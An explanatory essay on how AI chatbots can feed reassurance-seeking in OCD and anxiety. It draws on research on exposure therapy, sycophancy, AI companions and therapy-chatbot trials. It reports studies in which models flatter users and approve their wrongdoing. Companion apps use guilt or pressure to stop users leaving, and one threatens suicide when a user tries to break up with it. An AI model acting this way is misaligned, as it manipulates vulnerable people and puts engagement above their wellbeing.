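One suggestion that Mishara and colleagues collected is to ring frequent callers at regular times instead of waiting for them to ring. Hospitals have tried something similar with people who have attempted suicide, sending them postcards or phoning them on set dates after they go home. This contact comes whether or not the person is in crisis, so it shouldn't reinforce crises.

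Ghanbari, Malakouti and colleagues (2015), in *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, summarise the main trials up to 2014. The largest effect on deaths was in a study of 1,867 people in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. Those who received an education session and follow-up contact in addition to usual care were significantly less likely to die by suicide. The education session might have contributed as much as the follow-up contact.

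Trials of postcards have had conflicting results. A trial with 772 patients found no significant difference in how many attempted suicide again. In a trial in Tehran with 2,300 patients, postcards reduced attempts by 42%, with a plausible range from 11% to 63%.

Phone calls have a mixed record too. In one study of 991 patients, those who received calls at set times over a year made fewer further suicide attempts, and made them later. A trial with 139 patients found no significant difference. In France, researchers planned to phone some of 605 patients after one month and others after three, and found no significant difference between the groups overall. Among patients who received the one-month call, 12% attempted suicide again, compared with 22% of those with usual care, but people who answer the phone may already be doing better than those who don't.

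Ghanbari and colleagues may be too optimistic about follow-up. They counted significant results instead of pooling the trials, and their table of randomised trials includes a Taiwanese study that doesn't look randomised, comparing 1,076 people who received phone help with 197 who didn't. Still, none of the trials they describe found that regular contact made people more suicidal.

Scheduled contact might work better than a crisis card because it doesn't depend on a crisis, or because it reaches far more people. Fewer than one in five patients with a card ever used it, whereas a postcard goes to everyone, including those too ashamed or hopeless to ring. A chatbot that replies only when someone writes to it has the same limitation as the card.

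## Can instant reassurance keep anxiety going?

Crisis cards and postcards were meant for people in danger, whereas Colin mostly wants to know whether he has ruined his relationship with his sister. The worry is that each answer calms him for a while but leaves him more anxious in the long run. Clinicians know this pattern best from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to do things that bring relief (compulsions).

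In *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025), an article from the news site Vox, a New York writer with OCD said she was afraid that her partner would die on a flight, so she asked ChatGPT what the chances were. It replied that a crash was very unlikely. Then she wondered whether a crash was more likely with this kind of plane, or on this route. She kept asking questions for two hours, although she knew it wasn't helping.

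Anish and colleagues describe a cycle of distress, asking for reassurance and relief. In OCD, an intrusive doubt starts the cycle, and the doubt soon returns with a stronger urge to ask. The relief doesn't last because people with OCD tend to want complete certainty, and an answer like "very unlikely" leaves some uncertainty. A more detailed answer may only give them more details to doubt.

Most reassurance does no harm. Karr (2026), a psychologist who treats OCD, writes that everyone needs it sometimes and that it can help people move on. People with OCD keep asking for it in the hope that "this time the reassurance sticks".

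Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed people with each condition about what they wanted from an answer. Some people with OCD said they needed certainty, and one wanted to hear it from someone who knew better because "I don't trust myself". Only people with health anxiety wanted doctors and scans. Both groups wanted the other person to look confident and to show that they had considered the question carefully. A chatbot could meet both requirements with a fluent reply full of details from the question.

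Shame may also make a chatbot more attractive. Karr describes a study by Parsons and others which suggests that people go to someone they know for emotional support, but go online when they feel ashamed or fear being judged. A chatbot may therefore get questions that people would be afraid to ask a friend.

### Why exposure therapy leaves the question open

The standard psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention (ERP). Patients deliberately face what they fear and resist the compulsion that would normally relieve the fear. *Extinction and beyond*, a paper on how ERP works, gives the example of a patient afraid of a bathroom doorknob. If the patient expects something bad to happen, but touches the doorknob repeatedly and clearly comes to no harm, the fear should decline.

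A current explanation is that exposure creates a new association between the doorknob and safety, which competes with the old association with danger but doesn't erase it. According to Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, this learning depends on the gap between what patients predict and what happens. Patients also have to tolerate the uncertainty long enough to notice the gap.

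Suppose the patient asks whether the doorknob is safe and the therapist says yes. The patient still comes to no harm, but no longer expected any, and so learns little from the result. The patient may also credit the therapist's answer for this and need another one for the next doorknob. An ERP therapist would therefore rather leave the question open. Karr suggests that clients answer the doubt themselves with "maybe that will happen, maybe not".

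Some fears are harder to test than this. *Extinction and beyond* points out that an exposure might show a man that he won't harm anyone but still leave him afraid of what his violent thoughts mean. Colin's sister might not reply for a week, and even a friendly reply wouldn't prove that she had forgiven him. In cases like these, people have to learn to live with not knowing, and a chatbot that always has an answer gives them less practice at that.

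Leaving a question unanswered is hard on the person who asked it. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, notes that exposure and response prevention (ERP) often causes significant distress and that success frequently depends on trust in the therapist. A chatbot that simply refused to answer would cause similar distress without the trust that helps people bear it.

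### Do safety behaviours always get in the way?

Reassurance seeking is one of many safety behaviours, and experiments on the others give conflicting results. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Paul Salkovskis and colleagues, people with panic disorder who gave up their safety behaviours during a short exposure lost more of their fear than people who kept them. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD*, a systematic review, describes a study of videotaped exposure sessions in which children who did more to feel safe, such as checking for exits or repeatedly asking for reassurance, improved less. That study was not an experiment, though, and the most frightened children may have asked for more reassurance and also been harder to treat.

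However, Stanley Rachman and colleagues reported an experiment in 2011 in which people repeatedly touched something they found contaminating. Fear fell about as much in people who could clean their hands with a wipe after each touch as in people who had no wipe. Some therapists therefore allow a few safety behaviours at first, to help people who would otherwise refuse to start, then phase them out.

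The wipe may have been harmless because people used it only after they had touched the object and found that they could stand it. A chatbot's answer can come before any of that, and can persuade someone that there is nothing to find out. If this is the important difference, the effect on Colin depends on what he asks for. Help with a text to his sister would bring him closer to learning how she feels, but a tenth estimate of her mood would give him a reason not to write.

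Zaboski and colleagues similarly distinguish using AI to practise a skill from using it for reassurance. Their main test is how the person knows when to stop. Someone who asks for ideas for an exposure exercise stops when the list is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. The same request can turn from practice into reassurance-seeking, for example if a patient keeps revising the list until it feels perfect.

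### When relatives supply the answer

Before chatbots, family members gave much of this reassurance. Accommodation means taking part in another person's avoidance or reassurance rituals, such as by telling a son for the fifth time that the door is locked. *An Evaluation of Family-Based Treatment for OCD in Japan* reports that more than 95% of OCD patients' families do this. They mostly do it because it works in the short run.

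People whose families accommodate their OCD more tend to have more severe symptoms. *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, found this association in 16 of 17 studies. In one of them, relatives' participation in rituals correlated with the severity of both obsessions (0.52) and compulsions (0.54). These correlations are fairly strong, but they don't show which causes which. Severe OCD puts more pressure on a family to give in, so accommodation would rise with severity even if it did no harm.

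Studies of treatment help a little because they measure accommodation before the outcome. *Closing the Gap for Children with OCD* reports that young people whose families accommodated more beforehand did worse in treatment. It also describes a meta-analysis of 37 studies of 1,727 young people, in which treatments that involved the family reduced both OCD symptoms and accommodation. We would expect this if accommodation keeps OCD going, but symptoms may also have improved for other reasons, leaving families with fewer questions to answer.

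Therapists help families accommodate less without telling them to be colder. Karr describes a programme called Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions, in which parents make more supportive statements while they cut back on unhelpful accommodation. A parent might say that it's hard to be without a phone and that the child can manage it. Similarly, when Colin asked for the tenth time, an AI could in principle decline to estimate his sister's mood again and still be just as kind.

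### Therapeutic friction

Zaboski and colleagues apply this research to AI using the idea of "therapeutic friction", their term for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty a person needs to go through to learn that a fear was mistaken. They treat this friction as a property of the person's surroundings, so a patient who can tolerate doubt may still learn little if something nearby answers every question immediately.

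The amount of friction depends on five properties of the response:

- **Latency:** how quickly an answer arrives.
- **Certainty:** how fully it settles the doubt.
- **Specificity:** how closely it fits this particular fear.
- **Cost:** what the person has to do or give up to get it.
- **Repeatability:** how many times the person can get it before the source declines.

Colin's friend would make reassurance much harder to get, and might not even settle his doubt ("I don't know, she sounded pretty cross"). A chatbot offers it with almost no obstacles, though it may not offer certainty either. *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* (Friars and Flynn, 2025), a letter to an Irish psychiatric journal, adds that chatbots lack the social cues that normally tell people they have asked enough.

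Zaboski and colleagues propose three ways AI might erode friction. First, AI may be a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of something people or animals already respond to. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. A relative's reassurance is hesitant and limited by what the relative knows, whereas a user can rephrase a question to an AI until the reply is confident and fits the doubt exactly.

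The second route is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. If someone asks whether a door handle could have given them HIV, the AI might calmly list remote possibilities, which treats the fear as reasonable. Third, AI may take over the accommodating relative's role without the relative's limits. A mother can notice that her answers are part of the problem, talk to the therapist and agree to stop, whereas a chatbot doesn't reliably detect the problem and a therapist can't easily involve it in the treatment.

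Each route is a hypothesis, and the paper derives six predictions from them and says what would count against each.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The urge for certainty returns sooner after reassurance from an AI than from a person | It takes as long or longer to return |
| The properties of the answer cause the effect, whoever gives it | Varying them makes no graded difference, or the source still matters when they are equal |
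| Sycophantic replies weaken what people learn from exposure | People's expectations change just as much after such replies |
| Adding limits on AI reassurance to ERP helps patients who often seek it | ERP alone works as well |
| AI use explains some differences in how well ERP works that patients' adherence doesn't | The link disappears once the analysis accounts for adherence |
| What patients use AI for predicts the outcome better than how much they use it | The amount of use predicts it as well or better |

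The second prediction may be the most useful for designers. To test it, researchers would send every answer through one channel and vary whether it was hedged or certain, generic or tailored, immediate or delayed, and whether users could request unlimited new versions. If delay mattered but tailoring didn't, a company could slow its replies and keep them personal.

Of these properties, I'm least sure about the effect of certainty. Zaboski and colleagues expect an AI that hedges to remove less friction, because it leaves some doubt. But they also cite research in which people with OCD asked for more reassurance when an answer didn't sound certain enough, and the writer who feared the plane crash kept asking after a hedged answer. Hedging might therefore preserve the chance to learn but also prolong the conversation. Telling someone once that a crash is very unlikely, then declining to discuss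 types of plane, might work better than hedging every time.

The paper acknowledges that no study has yet examined whether reassurance from an AI weakens the learning that exposure depends on, so its argument rests on the similarity between chatbots and accommodating relatives. It doesn't treat AI as uniquely harmful, since a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would reduce friction in the same way. It also warns that an environment that never answers is not ideal, and that a clinician has to judge how much friction is right. It predicts that most patients will use AI for practical tasks, such as drafting emails, and says treatment should leave that use alone.

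### Why the quickest relief tends to win

Latency deserves a closer look, because people value rewards less the longer they have to wait for them. Psychologists often describe this with a formula for hyperbolic discounting:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is what a reward is worth to someone now, A is what it would be worth if it came immediately, D is the delay, and k is how steeply the person discounts delayed rewards. Suppose Colin, whose k is 0.5 per hour, wakes at four in the morning full of dread. He can write to the AI, do a breathing exercise that takes half an hour to work, or wait three hours for his friend to get up. The amounts of relief below are invented.

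| Source of relief | Amount (A) | Delay (D) | Value at 4 a.m. | Value 12 hours earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 6 | None | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| His breathing exercise | 7 | 30 minutes | 5.6 | 0.97 |
| His friend | 10 | 3 hours | 4.0 | 1.18 |

At four in the morning, Colin chooses the AI although it brings the least relief. If he had chosen at four the previous afternoon, when every option was 12 hours further away, he would have ranked them in the reverse order and planned to wait for his friend. This reversal may partly explain why people do things they have already decided are bad for them. In a December 2025 essay for Prospect, a writer with OCD recalls repeatedly turning to ChatGPT despite knowing that seeking reassurance online was a destructive compulsion.

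A short wait can change which option has the higher value. If the AI took ten minutes to reply, its value at four in the morning would fall to 6/(1 + 0.5 × 1/6), or about 5.5, just below that of the breathing exercise. In this example, any wait longer than about nine minutes would have the same effect.

However, this result depends heavily on the numbers. Distress may make Colin less patient. If his k rose to 2 per hour, the breathing exercise would be worth 3.5 and the AI with a ten-minute delay 4.5, so he would write to the AI. He would choose the breathing exercise only if the delay were longer than 21 minutes. A fixed delay might therefore work on mild evenings but fail on the worst ones. If he had no breathing exercise and no friend to turn to, a delay would only make him wait for the AI.

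Therapists also use delays to let clients learn that dread can ease before they get an answer. Karr asks clients to set a timer when they feel the urge to seek reassurance, starting at five minutes and gradually lengthening it. Five minutes wouldn't be enough for Colin to favour the breathing exercise in the example, but he might notice his dread easing a little, which he couldn't do with an instant reply. A client who sets a timer has also agreed to wait, unlike a user whose app imposes the delay.

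### Reports of compulsive chatbot use

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes probably the most detailed published case, that of "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. Hailey started using ChatGPT in 2024, when her boss suggested it for customer emails. Over the next two years, she came to ask it whether her messages sounded aggressive, whether a new partner was losing interest and whether she would get into graduate school. She used it several times a day when her life was uncertain, but could go days without it otherwise. Its predictions about graduate school upset her, but she found it hard to stop asking for them.

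Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter. She told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked it, "Are you just saying that?" She found replies more credible when they began with a warning that they would be hard to read, but she still asked for confirmation. A blunter AI might therefore not be enough to end a reassurance cycle, because people can doubt a harsh answer as easily as a kind one.

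Armstrong argues that there was "no stopping point" with ChatGPT, whereas friends or relatives would have become tired or recognised the pattern. This is plausible, but Hailey had often sought reassurance from other people before she used AI, and she used it most during events that would make many people anxious. As Armstrong acknowledges, one case can't show that ChatGPT caused her loss of confidence.

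*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts that mentioned AI or ChatGPT on a Reddit forum about OCD. Thirty-one described compulsions that involved seeking reassurance from AI, confessing to it or getting it to make decisions. Barkhuff searched for posts about AI and coded them alone, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common these compulsions are among people with OCD. The posts are more useful as examples of what can happen. One person said ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another said it had encouraged their compulsions.

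Another poster now asked ChatGPT the questions they used to ask their friends, and suspected that the friends thought the poster was better. This could also mislead a therapist, since a family might report that it had stopped giving reassurance while the patient was getting more than ever from a chatbot.

Barkhuff concludes that AI in its current form harms people with OCD. Most of the forum posts were negative about AI, but people are more likely to ask a forum for help with a habit they can't stop than to post about one that causes no trouble. One person wrote that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. That could be true, or they could be describing the temporary relief that follows an answer before the cycle continues.

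*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed people seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic. Patients with anxiety disorders used chatbots more than other patients did, and more often said a chatbot had helped them in a personal crisis. The researchers caution that feeling helped is not a clear sign of therapeutic value, and they leave open whether the chatbots reinforced reassurance seeking.

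Chatbots look better in tests with simulated users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play people with psychological vulnerabilities and another score the replies of nine chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier. OCD drew the least concerning replies of the five vulnerabilities tested, and requests for reassurance drew the least concerning replies of any kind of request. The scores for OCD were worse when the simulated user also wanted to depend on the chatbot or needed help with a risky plan.

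That is reassuring about short conversations, but none of these went beyond ten exchanges. The writer who feared the plane crash continued for two hours, and Hailey continued for two years. A reply that is sensible the first time may be accommodation the fortieth time, and the chatbot may not have access to the earlier exchanges if the user has started a new chat.

The little research that has followed people over time doesn't support the idea that AI makes them more anxious. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Anxious teenagers may just be more drawn to AI. However, dependence on AI is broader than reassurance seeking, and an average across many teenagers could hide harm to the few who ask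 the same question for hours.

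## What do AI companions reward in practice?

A chatbot's effect on Colin depends partly on how it responds when he says he feels terrible, when he copes, and when he tries to leave the chat. At these moments, some AI companions do much more than stay available.

### Do replies get warmer as distress grows?

ΔP is the difference a crisis makes to the attention a user gets. Someone could measure it for a real product by sending the app messages that differ only in how distressed the user sounds, then scoring the length and warmth of the replies.

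Researchers have built the parts of such a test. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) scores replies from 1 to 4 by how much they raise the emotional intensity. "That sounds frustrating" scores 1 because it is no more intense than what the user wrote. A reply scores 2 if it uses a stronger word than the user did, 3 if it describes an injustice or catastrophe the user hadn't mentioned, and 4 if it expresses the chatbot's own shock or disgust. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, sorts replies by what they do, such as comforting the user, agreeing with a belief, asking for more information or setting a limit.

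*Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses an AI to play a user who becomes more distressed. In the mild phase, the user is still coping and may joke about the problem. In the moderate phase, the user is struggling and may sound hopeless or trapped. The simulated user also relies on the chatbot more as the distress grows, so if the chatbot's replies changed, it would be hard to tell whether distress or reliance was the cause.

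*INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour in general-purpose models, found that the models set fewer boundaries as users became more vulnerable. The models were able to set boundaries, since all of them explained their technical limits when a user said the model was growing or learning, but they didn't do the same when a user was becoming emotionally dependent. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) later used the benchmark's measures to score replies to simulated users' disclosures, with a panel of three AI judges instead of one.

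A model that sets fewer boundaries with desperate users isn't necessarily warmer towards them, because its replies could still be brisk. But if Colin gets a reminder that he is talking to software when he sounds fine, and unqualified companionship when he sounds desperate, then ΔP for companionship is positive. The *INTIMA* results are also more than a year old, so they are a weak guide to any current product.

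Distress doesn't always bring a warm reply, either, and sometimes gets a worse response than small talk would. In one chat in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He replied that he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. Another user, upset about a relationship, felt the chatbot was blaming her for what had happened.

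### Approval whatever the user has done

A sycophantic model rewards almost anything a user does with approval. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models approved of the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had decided the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

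The researchers also tested models on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception and self-harm. When models took an explicit position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time. But a typical model took an explicit position on only about a fifth of the statements, and the 47% is an average over acts as different as forging a signature and self-harm, so it doesn't show how often an AI would approve of self-harm.

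Approval gives people little reason to behave well if they get it however they behave. If an AI takes Colin's side whether he apologises to his sister or ignores her, he gets no more approval from it for apologising.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own.

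After these live chats, people who had talked to the approving AI felt more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

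This matters for Colin because his distress began with a quarrel. An AI that says his sister overreacted might ease his dread that night but also make him less likely to ring her. The quarrel would then continue, and he would still need comfort. The experiments don't show that this happens, because they measured people's intentions after one conversation and not whether anyone made up.

People rated the approving AI's answers as better, trusted it 6% to 9% more and gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to return with similar questions. This may mean that approval reinforces asking an AI for advice, but the experiments didn't measure whether people actually returned. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the other AI had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may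 have been drawn to approval, or they may just have disliked being told off. The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants were generally more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who had the sycophantic AI than among those who had the neutral one. This small difference seems to have come mainly from feeling understood rather than feeling more certain.

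Other evidence suggests that people don't always want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on a wide range of decisions. Participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice. The advice generally moved them away from their first inclination, though less so when it was more sycophantic, and its useful information usually outweighed the flattery. These findings may apply less to Colin, who already knows what happened with his sister and wants to hear that it will be all right.

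Warmth and approval were also separable. Cheng and colleagues varied whether a reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, and the tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The damage came from the AI approving of what they had done. The approving AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. So an AI could be just as kind to Colin and still ask how the quarrel looked to his sister.

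A companion's approval can also reward avoidance. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. One told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do". A therapist would first want to know what she had retreated from. She came to trust the companion more and to ask for its judgement more often.

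### What happens after a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave while the app can still respond.

The researchers tested how six popular companion apps use that moment. In 200 conversations per app, an AI playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or pressure to try to keep the user in the conversation. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is a wellness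 app that belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows the results alongside each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. The table omits one rare tactic, which was to ignore the goodbye.

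| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| The user may not go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| The user owes an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
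| Leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to go. Many people stayed a little longer out of politeness, including one who wrote "You take care of yourself too" after several emotional pleas from Jessie.

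Even the most effective tactic gained less than a minute and a half, though. The experiment didn't measure whether people came back sooner or found the next goodbye harder, so it doesn't show that the replies reinforced anything. The tactics may even drive users away, since in a further experiment they made people more inclined to give up the app, especially when the messages were needy or coercive.

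Companies have a motive to design these replies to keep people in the app, because most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. But the tactic that held people longest was one of the less common ones in the audit, which would be odd if companies had tuned the replies for that purpose. Some of the clinginess may come from a language model playing a devoted lover as fiction often portrays one, though the effect on a user who feels guilty about leaving is the same whatever the cause.

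Guilt didn't explain any of the extra time in the experiment, but the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

### Companions that ask for care

Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants had been in relationships with their companions for months, and 13 of the 16 shared excerpts from their chats. The companions told them "I'm always here for you". Participants said that each reply ended with a follow-up question, which left no natural place to stop. When one man said that talking had made him feel better, his companion asked him to describe the feeling and said it had "all the time for you".

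The companions also sent messages about their own needs. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him and wouldn't accept her answer. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it was afraid he would stop talking to it if "life starts getting better". He immediately asked what was worrying it. The companion had presented his recovery as a threat to their relationship, and he was now the one giving reassurance.

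Another participant decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed the support. That would be a success by the standards of DBT phone coaching, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it, which has left her afraid to try another AI relationship. The character came from a book and was written as mentally ill, so the threat may have been part of the role, but she had not read the book.

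An app that is merely available leaves Colin to decide when to write and when to stop, but these companions also prompt contact and make it unpleasant to end. When one participant visited the city where her human boyfriend lived, her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she wasn't with it. If a message like that makes someone feel guilty and replying removes the guilt, the relief can reinforce replying, even though the app caused the guilt in the first place.

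Contacting someone first isn't a fault in itself. The hospitals that sent postcards to people who had attempted suicide did that too, but the recipients didn't have to do anything in return, including comfort the sender. Some companion apps even charge users for comforting the companion. One participant's companion would angrily block her after an argument, and her attempts to win him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay.

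Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online communities and approached some people who had already posted about their AI relationships, so ordinary users may have milder experiences. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share. The study can show that companions do these things, but not how often. Not every companion discouraged human contact. One told a participant that it might be good to go out and talk to people, then added that she would "always have me".

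### Dependence after disclosure and support

*From Reliance to Overreliance* gives a better idea of how common dependence is, because its researchers read whole conversations. They studied 114 chats from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, excluding chats that were only role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours that might point to emotional overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm connected with the AI.

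The researchers found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of those messages, much as a few people made most of the calls to Lifeline. The most frequent behaviour was telling the AI about one's private life, which most people would do with anyone they talked to for long, so the 63% is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers found a compulsive return to the AI only once, and five statements that the user had no need to talk to anyone else.

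Twelve conversations (10.5%) showed signs of harm. In these, users often expressed dependence after describing a problem and receiving support. For example, a woman who often talked to a chatbot called Lexa about her family and her relationship thanked it for the relief this gave her. A man who found a chatbot's stress advice useful said he meant to come back for more. We would expect this order of events if relief reinforces turning to the AI.

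We would also expect it if the chatbot was simply helpful, and the taxonomy can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Some of its overlaps are also close to circular. For example, emotional dependence on the AI and the harm called "dependency" appeared together in messages 11 times, but they are nearly the same thing.

Help and harm could also occur in the same relationship. One woman told her companion that it had helped keep her alive. She later said she felt guilty for not making more time for it.

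Teenagers seem to have similar experiences. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, which draws on 3,930 Reddit posts, describes a user whose chatbot character seemed upset whenever the user planned to be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if this would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. One person woke to find the site down and had a panic attack, and another was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people to use a companion almost every day.

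Some of the posts describe companions that made contact with people easier instead of replacing it. One user practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the confidence to confess their feelings to a crush.

The posts can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, then asked an AI to pick out quotations about dependence and similar problems. They also used an AI to judge which posts teenagers had probably written, and couldn't verify anyone's age.

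### When a disclosure ends the conversation

Suppose Colin writes one night that he has been thinking about suicide, and the chatbot gives him the number of a crisis line and ends the chat. The number may be what he needs, but he has also lost the conversation he came for, right after disclosing his suicidal thoughts. If that makes him mention suicide less often, the reply was a punishment in the operant sense, even if he thinks about suicide as much as before.

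A chatbot that ends the conversation when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts does nearly the opposite of what DBT therapists do, since that is when they would most want a client to call.

*DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating chatbot users, counts ending a conversation just after someone has shared something sensitive as a fault that distresses users. An app could therefore end a chat too early after a disclosure and also drag one out after a goodbye.

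Referring someone to human help can hurt even if the chat continues. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a woman who had been trying to work out her problems alone when her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she was beginning to hate herself and couldn't afford one. The advice was sensible, but it reminded her of help she couldn't get. The exchange doesn't seem to have taught her to hide her feelings, since she also told the chatbot she felt she had nothing else to live for. However, it isn't clear which conversation came first.

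Her case is evidence that a referral can upset someone, but it doesn't show that users learn to conceal suicidal thoughts. The former DBT client who now tends not to speak up when she feels bad is a closer example, though her experience was with human care. Some chatbot users have probably reacted to a cold reply in the same way, but the transcripts and interviews above don't show it.

A crisis message doesn't have to punish disclosure. If the chatbot gives Colin a crisis line number and keeps listening, he has lost nothing by being honest. If it becomes much gentler than usual, the reply might even reinforce the disclosure. Audits therefore need to record what else the chatbot does when it gives the number. *When Chatbots Accommodate* codes refusals, warnings, disagreement and referrals to professionals as a single category, so its counts for that category alone can't show whether a chatbot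 offered more help or withdrew it.

Leaving out the crisis line would also be dangerous. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research that found AI companions often gave inadequate or even harmful replies to users who disclosed a mental health crisis. A user in crisis may need a person's help quickly, whatever they learn about the app from the message.

If users mentioned suicide less after a company introduced a stricter script, the company couldn't tell from its chat logs whether they were feeling better, hiding their thoughts or confiding in a different app. It would need someone who couldn't cut off their access to ask them privately whether they were still having suicidal thoughts. If those thoughts were as common as before, the script would have reduced messages about suicide without making users safer.

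## What happens to people who use AI support for weeks or months?

In trials lasting a few weeks, people who used AI support usually felt somewhat better or no different by the end. Surveys that followed users for about a year have more worrying results. But people in those surveys chose how much to use AI, and unhappy people may choose to use it more.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers at Dartmouth College built a chatbot called Therabot and trained it on example dialogues between therapists and patients. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested it with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people the app and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted people to use it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without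 prompts for another four.

After four weeks, depression scores on a scale from 0 to 27 had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also fell more with Therabot, and all three were still lower in that group at eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in symptoms of depression. But people on the waiting list improved too, so the 3.5-point gap between the groups is a better measure of Therabot's effect.

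Participants used Therabot for about six hours in total, spread over an average of 24 days. They often started conversations themselves, and use rose in the middle of the night. This access, which is roughly what Colin has, left participants less depressed and anxious on average.

Therabot may be less soothing than Colin's chatbot, though. Nick Jacobson, who leads its development, told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that it encourages socially anxious users to approach the situations they fear, starting with easy ones. If a user says "I love you", it asks what makes them feel that way and doesn't claim to love them back. Jacobson thinks people need some attachment to Therabot to benefit from it, but he saw no sign of problematic use in the trial. He suggested this was partly because good therapy is tiring. This makes sense in operant terms, because a chat that demands effort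 is probably a weaker reinforcer than one that only comforts.

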